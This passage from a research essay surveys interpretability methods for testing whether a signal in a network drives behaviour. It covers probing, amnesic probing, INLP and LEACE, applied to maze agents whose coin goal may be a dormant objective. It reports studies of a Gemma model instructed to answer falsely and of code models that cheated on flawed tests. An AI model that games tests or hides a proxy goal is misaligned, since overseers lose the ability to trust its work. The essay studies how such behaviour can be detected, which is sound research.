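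They then computed one direction from the activations for moves that led to the ruler and another from the activations for moves that led to the card index. They did the same in the model before maze training, a comparison with the base model that Marks and colleagues lack. In the trained model, the directions separated words for pleasant emotions from words for unpleasant ones. Before maze training, the directions showed little of this separation.

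Another set of models received the opposite rewards, with the emoji swapped, and the effects followed the reward. A general effect of fine-tuning, or a property of one emoji, would not produce this result. A retrained linear probe usually could not tell the two sets of models apart, since their signs are simply reversed. Comparing the emoji with emotion words does show which one was rewarded, because the rewarded emoji lines up with pleasant emotions in both sets.

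The researchers also applied the directions from the trained model to the model without maze training. In that model, the directions did not track the maze's rewards, but they did track whether answers to maths and general knowledge questions were correct, even among answers given with similar confidence. Maze training therefore seems to have connected the ruler to a distinction the model already made between good and bad outcomes.

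This resembles the value axis that Jiang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. That axis distinguishes correct code from corrupted code, and answers that don't backtrack from answers that do. The model corrected itself less often when they pushed its activations towards the high end of the axis. In both projects, a direction related to reward also appears in tasks unrelated to the reward used to find or train it.

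Neither result shows that the model wants the ruler. A trained model nearly always moves towards it, so the direction could represent the move the model has learned to make rather than the move that earns a reward. The summary also reports a search for signs that the model liked the ruler outside the maze, but the results were unclear and it treats them as a null result. As with the value axis, the missing control is a twin model trained by imitation.

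## Does an objective signal that passes the controls drive behaviour?

The maze agent may go to the top right corner wherever the coin is, even if its signal for the walking distance to the coin passes every control. This is because a signal affects behaviour only if later layers respond to it.

A network has plenty of room for signals that later layers ignore. Say the agent's last layer multiplies 256 activations *h* by a matrix *W* to score four moves. If *v* is a direction for which *Wv* = 0, then

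*W*(*h* + *cv*) = *Wh* + *cWv* = *Wh*

and adding any amount of *v* leaves all four scores unchanged. A matrix with four rows and 256 columns has at least 252 independent directions like this. The last layer ignores them all, but a linear probe on the same activations can read any of them.

### Properties that the task did not require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task that did not require verb tense, then probed the networks for it. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, the researchers kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of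 all the pairs.

They then trained an MLP probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences. The probe's training and test sentences had different main verbs, so it could not succeed by memorising verbs. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. These are the probe accuracies for an LSTM that reads in both directions, where guessing would score 50%:

| Property | Pre-trained embeddings, property varied | Pre-trained embeddings, property constant | Random embeddings, property varied | Random embeddings, property constant |
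|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. Networks that started with random embeddings encoded less, but again about equally in both conditions. For tense, they were still about 13 points above chance, but an untrained network might do as well, so this need not be something they learned. The control also probably let in some present-tense sentences, because the automatic tense labels agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time.

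An artificial task avoids this leak. The networks decided whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings, never in first place, so it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes still detected the *c* well above chance. Networks with fewer activations solved the task equally well but encoded the *c* less, which suggests that the larger ones encoded it because they had spare capacity.

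### How training produces features with no immediate use

Training can also build features that do not help with the current output. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how this happens in transformers that learn to predict the next token. Take the activations at position *i* in some layer. Let *L_j* be the loss for the prediction made at position *j*, and *L̄_j* the same loss with the gradient blocked from passing through those activations. The gradient that updates the weights then has three parts:

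direct = ∇*L_i* − ∇*L̄_i*

pre-cached = Σ_{*j*≠*i*} (∇*L_j* − ∇*L̄_j*)

shared = Σ_*j* ∇*L̄_j*

Adding the three parts cancels the blocked terms and leaves the whole gradient. The direct part reinforces features at position *i* that help predict the next token. The pre-cached part reinforces features that later positions use through attention. The shared part never passes through these activations, but it still changes them because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A feature that is useful at one position can therefore appear at others where it isn't useful.

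One toy task requires pre-caching. Each sequence starts with random tokens and continues with whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the random part. During the random part, knowing that the previous token was "A" does not help the model predict the next token, but the model needs that information later. Two-layer transformers trained with the pre-cached gradient blocked could not learn this task.

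They also studied transformers trained on Othello moves, like Othello-GPT. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes can still decode the contents of these squares, but less well than those of other squares. They retrained the model and measured how far each part of the gradient pushed these features towards their final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean that the gradient helped to build the feature.

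| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that do not affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, and the shared influence appears to be the largest. Something similar may happen in a maze agent, because a convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of the image. A filter that learned to detect coins in the top right corner would also respond to coins elsewhere, even if the agent never needed to find one there.

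Models do use pre-cached features, but later, so anyone who intervenes on an objective signal should measure the agent's later moves as well as its next one. Rofin and colleagues removed features from the language model Gemma 2 and compared the change in its later predictions with the change in its next one. The features with the highest and lowest ratios between these two changes were disproportionately about code and other formal text.

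### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing a property from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They train a linear probe for the property, then delete the direction *w* that it reads:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

Now *w*·*h*′ = 0, so this probe gives the same output for every input. Other directions may still carry the property, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a new probe on what remains, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. With several labels, each round deletes one direction per label.

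Deleting any directions might harm the model, so one control deletes the same number of random directions. Another gives the model back the true labels for the deleted property and retrains the next layer. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

They applied this to BERT's last layer, which BERT uses to predict each word of a text. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because they were visible in the input.

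| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
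| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could identify where phrases start and end much better than chance, yet deleting this information did not harm word prediction. They also report that probe accuracy hardly correlates with a property's importance to the task (a rank correlation of 0.085). That correlation is weak evidence compared with the phrase-boundary result, because with six properties only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been significant.

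Even for phrase boundaries, the result depends on whether the word that BERT has to predict is visible. With the word hidden, accuracy started at 57.7%. Deleting information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Deleting the phrase-end information from a middle layer lowered accuracy further. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to predict a hidden word, mostly before the last layer. This would not have shown up in an experiment on the last layer with visible words.

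The large effects in the table are less reliable. BERT has 768 activations per word, so deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with INLP and two methods that delete fewer directions. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average activations of words without that label to the average for words with it. LEACE deletes just as few directions and provably removes all linear information about the property.

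| Property and method | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Grammatical relation, mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Grammatical relation, LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech (fine), INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Part of speech (fine), mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech (fine), LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

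With INLP, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the property, probably because 779 random directions cover all 768 dimensions and erase everything, while INLP's directions overlap and leave a little information intact. The other methods confirm that BERT uses grammatical relations, but deleting them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of more than 80.

All three methods remove only linear information, and later layers can sometimes rebuild the property from what is left. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the input words, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

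A probe's weights do not show which parts of its signal the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe for a Gemma 2 model instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into latents, then ranked the latents by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 200 latents in each ranking had 22 in common.

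Deleting latents that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the model's answer flipped between 13% of answers (with 16 latents) and 27% (with 54). Deleting latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was narrower, with 12.2% flipped for the shared latents, 8.5% for the probe-only latents and 1.0% for random ones. The shared latents were expected to flip more answers because they were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. It is more telling that deleting the probe-only latents moved the probe's own reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones, yet changed fewer answers.

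### When removing a signal changes nothing

Deleting a signal can also leave behaviour unchanged even though the model uses that signal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which the input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1.

| Input X | Intervention | A | B | Output Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
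| 1 | Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a small network has two components, A and B, and either can produce the network's behaviour alone. Deleting only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that the network uses neither. If she looked for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, she would find A alone or B alone, with no reason to prefer one. Larger networks have this problem too. *Dead Salmons* cites work on a "hydra effect" in language models, where other components compensate when researchers delete one.

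The last row of the table shows that setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output. The same is true of B, so writing in the value from a different input reveals both pathways. It is safest to try both values, because if Y were 1 only when A *and* B were 1, setting A to 1 when X is 0 would do nothing, but setting A to 0 when X is 1 would change the output.

But A = 1 with B = 0 never occurs when the network runs normally, so the intervention shows that A can control the output without showing that the network needs A on ordinary inputs. Unusual internal states can also change behaviour for unrelated reasons, which is why the Sokoban interventions and the value-neuron ablations needed random controls.

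Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible interventions can find a mechanism that is not there by fitting complex maps to random language models. The task was to name the person who receives something in a sentence, and the maps failed on sentences with names that were not in the training data. Anyone who uses a flexible map to edit an agent's goal should likewise test it on mazes and goal locations that were not used to train the map. Otherwise the map may have learned which activations produce which moves, without relying on any goal in the agent.

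### Testing for a dormant objective

In the maze agent's training levels, the coin is always in the corner, so signals for the coin's location and the corner's location lead to the same moves, just as A and B lead to the same output. If the researcher deletes the coin signal and the agent still reaches the corner, the agent may have been ignoring the coin signal all along, or it may have switched to the corner signal after the deletion. The same ambiguity would arise in CoinRun, where the proxy is the right-hand end of the level.

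She therefore needs inputs on which the coin and the corner disagree. She can move the coin, or leave it where it is and write a false location into the coin signal. If neither changes where the agent goes, the signal does not drive its behaviour on those levels. It might still be there, ready for use, and further training can test that. The table gives the results one would expect from four kinds of agent:

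| Agent | Delete the coin signal, coin in the corner | Write in a false coin location, coin elsewhere | Retrain briefly with coins in random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the coin | Gets lost | Goes to the false location | Has little to learn |
| Follows the coin, falls back on the corner | No change | Goes to the false location | Has little to learn |
| Follows the corner, computes the coin's location | No change | No change | Learns quickly |
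| Follows the corner, has no coin signal | No change | Has no signal to edit | Learns slowly |

On training-like levels, deleting the signal identifies only the first agent. The other three respond identically, although one of them pursues the coin and another could easily start pursuing it.

Retraining needs its own controls. The image classifiers in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* rely on a misleading feature because their last layer gives it too much weight, and retraining that layer for a few minutes can largely correct this. But if the last layer is linear and the rest of the network is frozen, retraining it is the same as training a linear probe for the correct answer. It confirms that the information needed for the correct answer was available, which an ordinary probe could have shown. The repair may also be incomplete. Le, Schlötterer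 and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the retrained classifiers remain susceptible to misleading features.

Retraining the whole agent is a more realistic test of what it might come to do, but could create a coin signal that wasn't there before. A good comparison would be an agent trained to reach the same corner in mazes without coins, which would navigate equally well but have had no reason to represent coins. If the original agent needs far fewer levels than this one to learn to seek moved coins, something it had already learned probably helped. To test whether that was the signal the probe found, the researcher could keep deleting the signal while she retrains the layers after it. If the signal helped, learning should slow down more than when she deletes the same number of random directions.

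There may be no dormant signal to find. In *What shapes feature representations?*, a 2020 study of networks trained on an easy and a difficult feature, the difficult feature became much harder to decode when the easy one was the better predictor of the answer. Non-linear probes trained on 2,048 examples could not recover it either. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows theoretically that networks learn the right feature only if it predicts the training labels with much less noise than the misleading one. The maze does not meet this condition, because the corner and the coin both predict the reward perfectly. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks learned a misleading feature and then forgot it late in training if its correlation with the label was weak. The finished agent could similarly have lost a signal that an early checkpoint contained.

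The same tests would suit the language models that Beigi and colleagues retrained with complete programming tests. Those models nearly stopped cheating but could still describe the flaws in the old programming tests. Deleting whatever the models represent about the flaws might change nothing on problems where an honest solution also passes the flawed tests, so a better experiment would use problems that the models can pass only by cheating. If they still did not cheat, the researchers could bring back the flawed reward and compare how quickly cheating returned in these models and in the copies trained on random rewards, which had lost much of their knowledge of the flaws.
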